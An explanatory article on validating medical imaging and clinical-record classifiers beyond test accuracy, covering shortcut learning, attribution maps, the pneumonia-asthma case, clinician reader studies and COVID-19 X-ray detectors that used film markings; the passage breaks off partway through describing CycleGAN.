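# Validating machine learning in medicine and neuroscience by checking which features a model uses

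## What test accuracy shows and what it leaves open

Most machine learning in medicine and neuroscience is classification. A program takes in an X-ray, a brain scan or a patient's record and returns a probability, such as the probability that the patient has pneumonia or that the person in the scanner is looking at a face. To build the program, developers collect thousands of examples, each with the right answer attached (the label), and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. The trained program is called a model. Nobody knows at the start what rule the model uses to get from the input to the probability, because the rule came from training and was not written by a person.

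Validating a model means finding out whether it is fit for use on patients. Researchers have mostly done this by counting how often the model is right. But a model can be right for reasons unrelated to the disease, so some researchers want validation to also check which features of the input the model uses.

### How developers validate a classifier

Developers train a model on part of their data, often 80 percent of the patients, and keep the rest for testing. A *held-out test* measures how well the model does on this remaining data, which comes from the same source as the training data. Its main purpose is to catch memorisation, because a model with millions of adjustable parameters can memorise its training images and then do badly on all others. Developers have to split the data by patient rather than by image, or X-rays of the same person can end up in both parts. Near-identical samples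 cause the same problem, which *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* discusses under the name "doppelgänger".

When data are scarce, developers use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts (folds), train five models, each on a different four of the parts, and test each model on the part left out. Every patient then serves once as a test case, and the spread of the five scores shows how much the result depends on the split.

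A classifier returns a probability, so its accuracy depends on the threshold chosen for calling a case positive. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*External validation* measures a model on data from a different hospital, scanner or study. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary models on X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings (ECGs), lung sounds and discharge summaries, then tested each model on the same kind of data from elsewhere. Across 13 datasets, the average AUC fell from 0.87 on held-out data to 0.68 on external data. The drops varied widely. One chest X-ray model fell only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77, while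 a COVID-19 detector fell from 0.99 to 0.64.

### Why a held-out test cannot expose a shortcut

An invented example shows how such a fall can happen, and how a model can be just as bad without one. Suppose a hospital's dataset has equal numbers of X-rays with and without pneumonia, and a small text marker appears on 90 percent of those with pneumonia and 10 percent of those without. Suppose also that the trained model uses only the marker, so it labels an X-ray "pneumonia" if the marker is there and "healthy" if it isn't.

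The developers hold out 200 films, 100 positive and 100 negative. The model correctly classifies the 90 positive films that carry the marker and the 90 negative films that lack it, so its accuracy is 180 out of 200, or 90 percent. The AUC is also 0.90. In 81 percent of random pairs of one positive and one negative film, only the positive film has the marker. In another 18 percent, the model scores both films the same, and these ties count as half (0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90).

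| Where the developers test the marker-only model | Marker on positive films | Marker on negative films | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out films, same hospital | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.90 |
| A hospital that uses no markers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| A hospital with the same marking habit | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.90 |
| A test set with the marker on half of each group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

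The held-out score cannot distinguish this model from one that bases its predictions on the lungs and is right 90 percent of the time. Because the split was random, the marker appears in the same proportions in the held-out films as in the training films. Cross-validation has the same problem because, as Ong Ly and colleagues point out, a bias in how a hospital acquires its data spreads evenly over all the folds. A larger dataset from the same hospital would only make the 90 percent estimate more precise.

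External validation would expose the model at a hospital without markers, where it would call every film healthy and miss every sick patient. But at a hospital that uses markers the same way, the model would score 90 percent again and pass. This can also happen with real data. DeGrave and colleagues warn in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that a model may find the same shortcuts in internal and external data. A drop in the external score is not proof of a shortcut either, because memorisation or a different mix of patients could also cause it.

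The test in the last row of the table reliably makes the model fail. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) gives a similar example in which a model tells two diseases apart by the scanner's manufacturer. Its accuracy drops to 50 percent when each manufacturer supplies half the images of each disease. But someone can build such a test set only if they already suspect the manufacturer, or the marker, and have a record of which images it applies to.

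An *intended feature* is a property of the input that experts accept as evidence for the diagnosis or brain state and must name before testing, such as a cloudy patch in the lung for pneumonia. A *shortcut* is a cue, such as the marker, that predicts the label in the available data but is not an intended feature and may not predict the label elsewhere. A *confounder* is a variable that influences both the input and the label, creating a correlation that a model can exploit. Frailty could be the confounder behind the marker, because frail patients catch pneumonia more often and are also more likely to be X-rayed in bed, with a portable machine whose films carry the marker.

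In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) try to distinguish these terms, which the literature uses loosely and often as synonyms. They stress that the task determines which features are relevant. They also explain why models learn shortcuts. Training provides images and labels but doesn't specify what makes a film positive, so a model can use any cue that fits the labels. If the faint lung signs give the right answer 80 percent of the time and the marker gives it 90 percent of the time, training favours the marker.

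This failure has an older name, the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin who seemed to read and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a forefoot. Hans could answer new questions and, less willingly, questions from strangers, so he had passed a held-out test and something like external validation. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes experiments from 1904 in which he and his colleagues showed the horse numbers on cards. Hans was right 98 percent of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8 percent when nobody present did. With large blinders on, he was right 89 percent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 percent when he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number. Asking Hans more questions would not have uncovered this. Pfungst had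 to remove one source of information at a time, and remove it completely. Earlier trials with smaller blinders, which Hans could perhaps see past, had persuaded several observers that he needed no visual cue.

Researchers have since documented many medical cues like the head jerk. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the make of an MRI scanner, surgeons' pen marks on skin, chest drains, and the letters that mark left and right on a film. People can see some of these cues if they look for them, but models can also predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts find no sign of it.

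Ong Ly and colleagues devised a test for shortcuts that people cannot see. They randomly shuffled the pixels of each image, the time points of each recording, and the words and letters of each text. This removes everything an expert could interpret and keeps only properties like the proportion of bright to dark. Models trained and tested on the shuffled data still reached an average AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then estimated each ordinary model's external AUC as its held-out AUC minus the shuffled AUC plus 0.5. The estimates averaged 0.64, close to the observed 0.68, but for ECGs the estimate was 0.52 and the observed value was 0.70. This is probably because shuffling leaves some real evidence in the ECGs, since a thickened heart muscle raises the voltages whatever their order. Even if a high score on shuffled images does come from a shortcut in the data, it doesn't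 show whether the ordinary model, trained on intact images, relies on that shortcut.

### What an explanation method returns

Explanation methods are meant to address that last point by giving information about how a model reaches its outputs. Most commonly, they produce an *attribution map*, which gives each pixel, voxel (the three-dimensional pixel of a scan) or input variable a score meant to show how much it mattered to the output. Software often draws the map as a heat map over the image. Some methods compute the scores from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Others replace parts of the input with average values and record how the output changes. For the marker-only model, a good map would show high scores in the corner of the film and low scores in the lungs.

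A *counterfactual image* is a version of the input altered so that the model changes its answer. If a model relies on a marker in a chest film, the counterfactual would be the same film with the marker erased and the lungs untouched. A readable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to predict its behaviour from its structure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines interpretability in roughly these terms. An example is a risk score that adds set numbers of points for age and low blood pressure.

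The proposal is to make the output of explanation methods part of validation. Experts write down the features the model should use, the developers run an explanation method on the trained model, and the experts compare the two. If they match, the model has passed a check that accuracy cannot provide. If the heat map instead highlights an unintended feature, such as a marker on the image, the developers reject or repair the model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, illustrate the hoped-for benefit with an example from breast screening, though they doubt that current methods can deliver it. A radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis if she learned that the model had based it on the tissue she had identified as cancerous. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) combines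 this check with the usual one, evaluating both whether chest X-ray models attended to the diseased regions and whether they still performed well on external data.

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, regard explanation as a natural next step after held-out testing, because it lets a human expert inspect the model's strategy. They also show how an expert can approve a faulty model. Suppose the X-ray model had learned to use both the lungs and the marker, and a hospital that never marks its films wants to buy it. The model is accurate on the hospital's films, and every heat map highlights the lungs because there is no marker to highlight. It starts making errors when the hospital receives marked films from elsewhere.

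### Which inputs change the output, inform about the label, or belong to the disease

Saying that a model "uses" a feature can mean different things, and a heat map does not show which meaning applies. It can mean that the feature changes the model's output, which depends on the model. It can mean that the feature carries information about the label, which depends on the data regardless of the model. Or it can mean that the feature causes or results from the disease, which is a medical question. For the marker-only model, the answers differ. The marker changes the output and carries information about the label at this hospital but not at the next, and it has no part in the disease. The cloudy patch in the lung results from the disease and carries information about it at every hospital, but erasing it would not change the output.

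Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how easily an attribution score slides from the model to the data. They study Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. One reveals a patient's inputs one at a time, notes how the expected output moves as each arrives, and averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\right]$$

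Here $M$ is the number of inputs, $R$ runs over the orders, $S^R$ is the set of inputs that come before input $i$ in $R$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The problem is that this expectation can be defined in two ways. One uses the known inputs to estimate the unknown ones, so a large waist raises the expected body mass index (BMI). The other fills in the unknown inputs independently of the known ones.

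Chen and colleagues trained a simple model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. The version of the scores that cuts the link between correlated features gave BMI a score of zero, which is correct because changing BMI cannot change this model's output. The version that keeps the link gave BMI a positive score, because BMI correlates with inputs the model does have. Keeping the link can be useful for discovery. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the scores that kept the link found more of the 40. But they are the wrong scores for checking a model against a list of intended features, because they can give positive scores to features the model doesn't use.

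Even the version that suits the purpose needs careful interpretation. For a linear model, it reduces to $\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the input's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. A patient of exactly average age therefore gets a score of zero for age, however large its weight in the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for a broad class of methods, a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. The paper gives the example of a watermark on an X-ray. The direct way to learn whether the watermark affects the output is to change the watermark and see whether the output changes.

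An input can change a model's output without carrying information about the label by itself. It may be a suppressor variable, which helps the model remove noise from another input. Inferring causes from the inputs a model uses is harder still. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald et al., 2015) shows that a brain signal can help a model work out which stimulus a person received without being an effect of that stimulus.

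A feature can have a real link to a disease and still not be one the model was intended to use. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air around it, by putting a drain into the chest, so a model that relies on drains will find many true cases. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) rightly treats drains as a shortcut, because a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and the model is meant for patients who do not have one yet.

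In a readable model, anyone can look up the weights to see which inputs change the output. Haufe and colleagues argue that this is not enough to establish what a weight means. The same weight can reflect a cause of the disease, a confounder or a correction for noise, and telling these apart requires knowing how the data came about.

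## Pneumonia: what clinicians can and cannot catch by reading an explanation

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose internal numbers don't translate into a rule people can read. On one dataset, they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that multiplies each of the patient's variables by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers nevertheless decided to use logistic regression on real patients.

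They did so because of a rule from a third method, which was less accurate than the neural networks but produced a list of rules that people could read. According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that gave them a low risk was therefore right about the patients in the data. But the prediction was meant to decide who could stay at home, and an asthma patient at home would not get the treatment that had made the risk low.

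As with the marker on the X-rays, neither a held-out test nor external validation at a hospital with the same admission habits could have revealed the problem. Even a list of intended features might not have helped, since most doctors would include asthma, and the model's error was to treat asthma as lowering the risk rather than raising it.

The researchers knew several ways to repair the neural networks, such as removing the asthma variable or retraining without asthma patients. They abandoned the networks because they didn't know what else might need repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received especially intensive treatment, and the networks could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The decision was a precaution, since nobody had checked the networks for the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues infer that it was there because simpler methods had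 found it. Logistic regression had also learned the pattern, but the researchers could correct that model by changing one weight.

### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model as readable as logistic regression and as accurate as methods that people could not read. They went back to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 died. It had 46 variables for each patient, such as age, temperature, blood tests and earlier illnesses. They trained on 9,847 patients and held out 4,352.

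They used a *generalized additive model* (GAM), which has one curve for each variable:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, $x_j$ is the patient's value for variable $j$, and $f_j$ is the curve that turns this value into a risk score. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the baseline risk. The function $g$ turns a probability $p$ into log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, so that scores can be added while the probability stays between 0 and 1. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

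A clinician reads the model by looking up the patient's value on each curve and adding the scores. A baseline risk of 10 percent corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. The age curve is flat at −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If all other scores are zero, a 40-year-old has a risk of about 8 percent and an 86-year-old about 14 percent. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises a risk of 10 percent to about 23 percent or more.

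Some variables matter only in combination, so the researchers also trained a version with 10 extra terms, each for a pair of variables. A reader can view each term as a small heat map. The one for age and cancer, for instance, shows cancer adding the most risk in the youngest patients.

Making the model readable did not reduce accuracy on this dataset. The AUC was 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees, 0.854 for the GAM and 0.857 for the version with pairs. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, only slightly more than the version with pairs did.

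The asthma pattern turned up again. Asthma is a yes-or-no variable, so its curve has two values, and the score for "yes" was below zero. An expert can set this score to zero or redraw the curve so that asthma adds to the risk. The other curves stay the same, and because each curve averages zero over the training patients, removing one does not bias the predictions. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less safe. Caruana and colleagues warn that curves change when variables are added or removed, because effects shift between correlated variables. The 46 variables also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which a retrained model could use to identify some asthma patients.

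The researchers also found two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected the same cause, that these patients get earlier or more treatment, but said that someone would have to investigate before editing the curves.

Other oddities came from record-keeping. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data had no patients in this range. The hospitals had entered every normal heart rate as zero. The researchers could only guess why risk jumped slightly at ages 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement or a change of insurance, and the second might be an artefact of the model.

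Catching the asthma problem required a named variable and an expert who knew that its effect pointed the wrong way. The curve alone doesn't show the error. Doctors knew from outside the data that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that hospitals treat patients with asthma differently. Where nobody has such knowledge, as with the jump at 86, reading the curve only raises a question. Even a correct reading explains the model rather than the disease, and readable models can mislead people about which inputs carry information.

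A model can also have too many terms to go through. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model of this kind to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, so for each of three patients they showed only the six that added most to the patient's risk.

Caruana (2017) later argued in a lecture that nobody should use a model until a human expert can understand and edit it, even if it was trained on a million patients and has an AUC of 0.95. The asthma case shows that reading a model can reveal a fault that measuring its accuracy would miss. But it doesn't show how many faults experts overlook, because nobody planted known faults in the model and counted how many the experts found.

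### Clinicians shown a deliberately biased model

In a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan planted faults in models to test whether clinicians would notice them if they could see an explanation of each model's predictions. Regulators had suggested that explanations could protect against biased models, but nobody had established that they do.

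The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, each worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure in a web survey. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians made separate judgments about whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways.

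Clinicians diagnosed the first two cases without a model, and their baseline accuracy was 73 percent. In the next six, they also saw a model's score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis. According to BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the study's registration, the scores came from a standard model in three of these cases and from a model biased on one of the diagnoses in the other three. The ninth case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

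The explanation was a heat map over the chest X-ray. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted pneumonia with high probability for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density.

| Model shown | Change in accuracy, prediction alone | Change in accuracy, prediction with heat map |
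|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy from 73 percent to about 62 percent without heat maps and about 64 percent with them, so the heat maps gave little or no protection. Without heat maps, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patient did not have, and the heat maps did little to prevent these false positives.

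Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had deliberately made the explanations obvious. The heat maps for the biased model highlighted only parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, and the researchers had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the prediction. Subtler heat maps would presumably help clinicians even less.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop in a passage about the "counterproductive effects of transparency". This reads too much into the figure. Clinicians who saw the biased predictions without an explanation lost 11.3 points, so the predictions caused the drop and the heat maps failed to reverse it.

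The study is limited because its participants answered a web survey instead of treating real patients, and they were younger than the average clinician. They were also people who decide on treatment, and specialists with more experience of images might have understood the heat maps better. But bad advice can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent for inexperienced ones. The radiologists saw no explanations, so the experiment shows only how strongly a suggestion alone can sway a specialist.

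### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence is mostly consistent with Jabbour's result, at least for heat maps. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. Nearly half appeared in 2025, and most were small, with a median of 10 clinicians.

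Clinicians generally liked the explanations, and 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust reported that explanations increased it. But more trust is only good if the model is reliable. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two reported an improvement, two reported harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

In one of the two studies that reported harm, ten clinicians followed the model 86 percent of the time regardless of the kind of explanation they saw, even though the researchers had included cases the model got wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

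The largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues discuss involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, but they left it out of their main analysis because its researchers drew the explanations by hand instead of computing them from a model. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with added numbers made the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. This weakens the objection that Jabbour's participants simply lacked training in reading images.

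*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) tested eight kinds of explanation on 28 doctors and five medical students. The participants saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each kind. Across all eight kinds, 50 percent trusted the incorrect diagnoses, and heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. When participants used their favourite explanation, a box around the suspicious area together with a written report, 32 percent of their diagnoses were false and 20 percent were partly false. The survey was small, and a real product would not be wrong half the time, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that participants still made many errors with a popular explanation.

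One reason may be that clinicians do not look more closely at an explanation when they most need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, researchers recorded where intensive care doctors looked as they assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and received AI advice that was safe in some cases and unsafe in others. Ud Din and colleagues report that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

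Other evidence suggests that explanations can help. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mentions a study that mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. An overall score like this can rise because clinicians accept more good advice, even if they reject no more of the bad. In Jabbour's study, heat maps produced a small gain of this kind with the standard model. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) also cites research in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but gave experts no significant benefit.

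The two studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that found better protection from wrong predictions used other kinds of explanation. One gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis. The other showed 16 clinicians similar earlier cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. Ud Din and colleagues think these methods work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of glancing at a highlighted area. That is plausible, but 26 clinicians are too few to confirm it. Catching an occasional wrong prediction is also a different problem from catching a model that is wrong about every patient over 80.

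### Auditing a model and judging one prediction

The experts in the asthma case and in Jabbour's study had different jobs, so the two results on whether experts can catch a fault by reading an explanation do not necessarily conflict. Caruana and colleagues were auditing a model before release, whereas Jabbour's clinicians were judging single predictions. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly distinguishes making sure that a model will work on new patients from helping a clinician decide about a particular patient. Both are harder when nobody knows how the model works.

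An auditor has a much easier task than a clinician. A developer checking the age-biased model could plot its pneumonia score against age for thousands of patients and see a jump at 80. A clinician sees one 85-year-old and a heat map with bright spots on the bones. She has to realise that the bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the model is unreliable and disregard its score. The score might even be right, since many 85-year-olds do have pneumonia. She also has little time and can't repair the model.

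*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the variables that contribute most to a model's correct predictions may also contribute most to its incorrect ones, so the explanation of a single wrong prediction can look normal. The checklist advises developers to compare the variables that contribute most across groups of correct and incorrect predictions, and to use explanations of the whole model to look for systematic bias.

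*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes another fault that came to light in this way. A model for predicting deaths in intensive care had used a large number of hospital records, and nobody had selected the variables first. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The prediction for a single patient could be accurate even when the explanation cites such a visit, but someone auditing the model would learn from that explanation that the predictions could go wrong if visiting habits change.

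Jabbour recommends careful validation to find biased behaviour before a model reaches clinicians. Her results are evidence against relying on clinicians at the bedside to catch it, but they give no reason to drop explanations from validation. Grote adds that understanding a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to work on new patients, and some philosophers would rely on clinical trials instead.

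Auditing an image model is also harder than auditing a model that uses a table of patient records. A doctor can immediately judge features named "asthma" or "priest's visit", but no doctor can say whether a brighter pixel in the upper left corner of an X-ray should raise or lower the risk of pneumonia. The developer can look at thousands of heat maps where the clinician sees one, but still has to work out what the bright areas represent.

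## COVID-19 detectors that read the X-ray's markings

In early 2020, laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce, and many research groups trained models to detect the disease on chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, medical students also working on doctorates in computer science at the University of Washington, doubted that the models had learned to recognise the disease. With their supervisor, Su-In Lee, they published *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* as a preprint in October 2020 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Their study is the fullest early example of using explanation as part of validation, combining external validation, two kinds of explanation and edits to individual X-rays.

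As DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, research groups published directions for making their models instead of the trained models. DeGrave's team therefore trained its own models in the same way. For the preprint, the team used DenseNet-121, an image-recognition network that several of the published detectors also used, and trained it on five random splits of the data. The study tests a common method, so its results are not measurements of any particular published detector.

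### Positives from one source, negatives from another

The first dataset was modeled on the one used for the best-known detectors. Nearly all its negative films came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, a single US hospital, which supplied 112,120 X-rays. The positive films came from GitHub-COVID, an online collection of 408 X-rays, 312 of them from patients with COVID-19. Its curators had cropped most of the 408 from figures in scientific papers.

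Every positive film came from GitHub-COVID, but only 96 of the 112,216 negative films did. Anything that differs between the two sources, such as the lettering or the cropping, predicts the disease almost perfectly. A model that recognised only the source would have an AUC above 0.999. DeGrave and colleagues call this near "worst-case" confounding. Such confounding also makes a popular family of remedies ineffective. These remedies train a model so that its internal features do not reveal where a film came from, but a model that could not tell these two sources apart could hardly tell which patients were infected.

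In an earlier study of pneumonia, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how a difference between hospitals affects what a model learns. They pooled films from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The labels recorded pneumonia on 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2 percent of the NIH films. Sorting the pooled test films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on the images reached 0.931 on the pooled films, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on the NIH films. Much of its pooled score must have come from telling the hospitals apart. The hospitals were easy to distinguish, since another model identified the right one for more than 99.9 percent of the films from each.

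To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5 percent of every set, and only the share of cases from each hospital varied. They tested models trained on these sets on held-out films from the same two hospitals and on films from a third source in Indiana.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
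|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the differences between the hospitals grew, the models did better on held-out films and worse on the Indiana films. The Indiana set included only 39 films with pneumonia, so each external AUC is uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction, but a shortcut would produce this pattern. The COVID-19 dataset is even more extreme than the table's outer rows.

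For their second dataset, DeGrave and colleagues looked for more similar sources. They took 96,270 negative films from one hospital in Valencia, Spain, and 1,596 positive films from hospitals in the same region. A single research team had published both collections. Some differences remained, because the positive films came from several hospitals and from a different period.

### How far the scores fell, and possible causes

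In the preprint, models trained on the first dataset had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out films and 0.76 on the Spanish films. For models trained on the Spanish films, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the first dataset. Taking positives and negatives from the same region did not prevent this drop.

DeGrave and colleagues describe the first of these drops, from 0.992 to 0.76, as a loss of half the model's performance. This is correct if one counts from chance, which is 0.5, because the model's margin above chance fell from 0.492 to 0.26. A news article from the university's Allen School of computer science reported that accuracy had halved, which is a different and larger loss.

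The researchers checked whether causes other than shortcuts could explain the drop in scores on external films. Complex models might be especially prone to learning accidental patterns, so the researchers trained two simpler kinds of model. These scored between 0.75 and 0.93 on held-out films and between 0.49 and 0.70 on external ones, and their external scores were worse than the original models'. The original models had also learned to predict 14 other chest findings alongside COVID-19, but versions that predicted only COVID-19 fell just as steeply, from 0.990 to 0.74 and from 0.998 to 0.62.

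Another possible cause was that the datasets defined a positive case differently. Scientific papers tend to print X-rays on which the disease is visible, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when the X-ray is normal. A model that had learned the real signs of COVID-19 could still miss patients without them. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish X-rays, counting as positive only those on which a radiologist had noted definite or possible signs of the disease. The scores of models trained with these labels still fell from 0.973 to 0.74.

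These checks make shortcuts the most likely cause, but they don't rule out every other cause. If one hospital's films have more contrast than another's, a model trained on one set could do badly on the other even if it uses only the lungs. The scores also don't show which shortcuts the models had learned.

### What the attribution maps highlighted

To look for the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues drew attribution maps using a method called *expected gradients*:

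$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the film under study, $x_i$ is the brightness of its pixel $i$, and $f$ is the model's output. The method picks a reference film $x'$ at random from a collection $D$, which in this study was a set of COVID-negative training films. It blends the two films in a proportion $\alpha$, which ranges from 0 (all reference) to 1 (all $x$). It then calculates how fast the output for the blended film changes as pixel $i$ gets brighter, and multiplies this rate by the difference in that pixel's brightness between the two films. The score $\phi_i$ is the average of this product over many reference films and mixtures.

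The pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this film and its average output for the reference films. A map therefore shows how much each pixel contributed to this film scoring higher or lower than a typical negative film. For a linear model, the score has the same form as the Shapley score, so an important pixel gets zero if its brightness is average. The preprint's claim that such methods provably give importance to every important pixel is therefore too strong.

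Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. But many highlighted the side markers (the letters or metal tokens for left and right), which differed in style between the positive and negative sources. The maps also highlighted arrows and other annotations found only on GitHub-COVID films, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the diaphragm (the muscle below the lungs). On one positive film, the map highlighted only the diaphragm. Apart from the lungs, radiologists do not routinely check any of these for signs of COVID-19.

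Someone who inspects only a few maps can miss problems like these. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that its faults become clear only over many images.

The researchers interpreted the bright diaphragms and edges as signs of how the patient had stood and which side the X-ray beam had come from. That is a reasonable guess, but the maps alone cannot confirm it. Later experiments with watermarks showed that attribution maps can also highlight a conspicuous object that a model does not use.

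DeGrave and colleagues tried to check their maps. On 100 films that the model had classified as negative, they replaced the highest-scoring 10 percent of pixels with the corresponding pixels of an average positive film. The effect differed significantly from that of replacing random pixels. However, the preprint's text and a caption give opposite directions for the difference, so this check provides little evidence about the maps.

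### Turning negative films into positive ones

The second explanation method produced altered films instead of maps. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The researchers used a version called CycleGAN, which has two generators. The generator $G$ turns a negative film $X$ into a positive one, and $F$ turns a positive film $Y$ into a negative one. Each has its own discriminator. The contest between $G$ and its discriminator $D_Y$ has this objective:

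$$L_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_Y[\log D_Y(Y)] + \mathbb{E}_X[\log(1 - D_Y(G(X)))]$$

$D_Y$ estimates the probability that a film is a real positive. Training adjusts $D_Y$ to raise this quantity and $G$ to lower it, so $G$ improves by making films that its discriminator mistakes for real positives. This alone would not be enough, because $G$ could turn every patient's film into the same convincing positive. A second term penalises any failure to get the original film back after a round trip:

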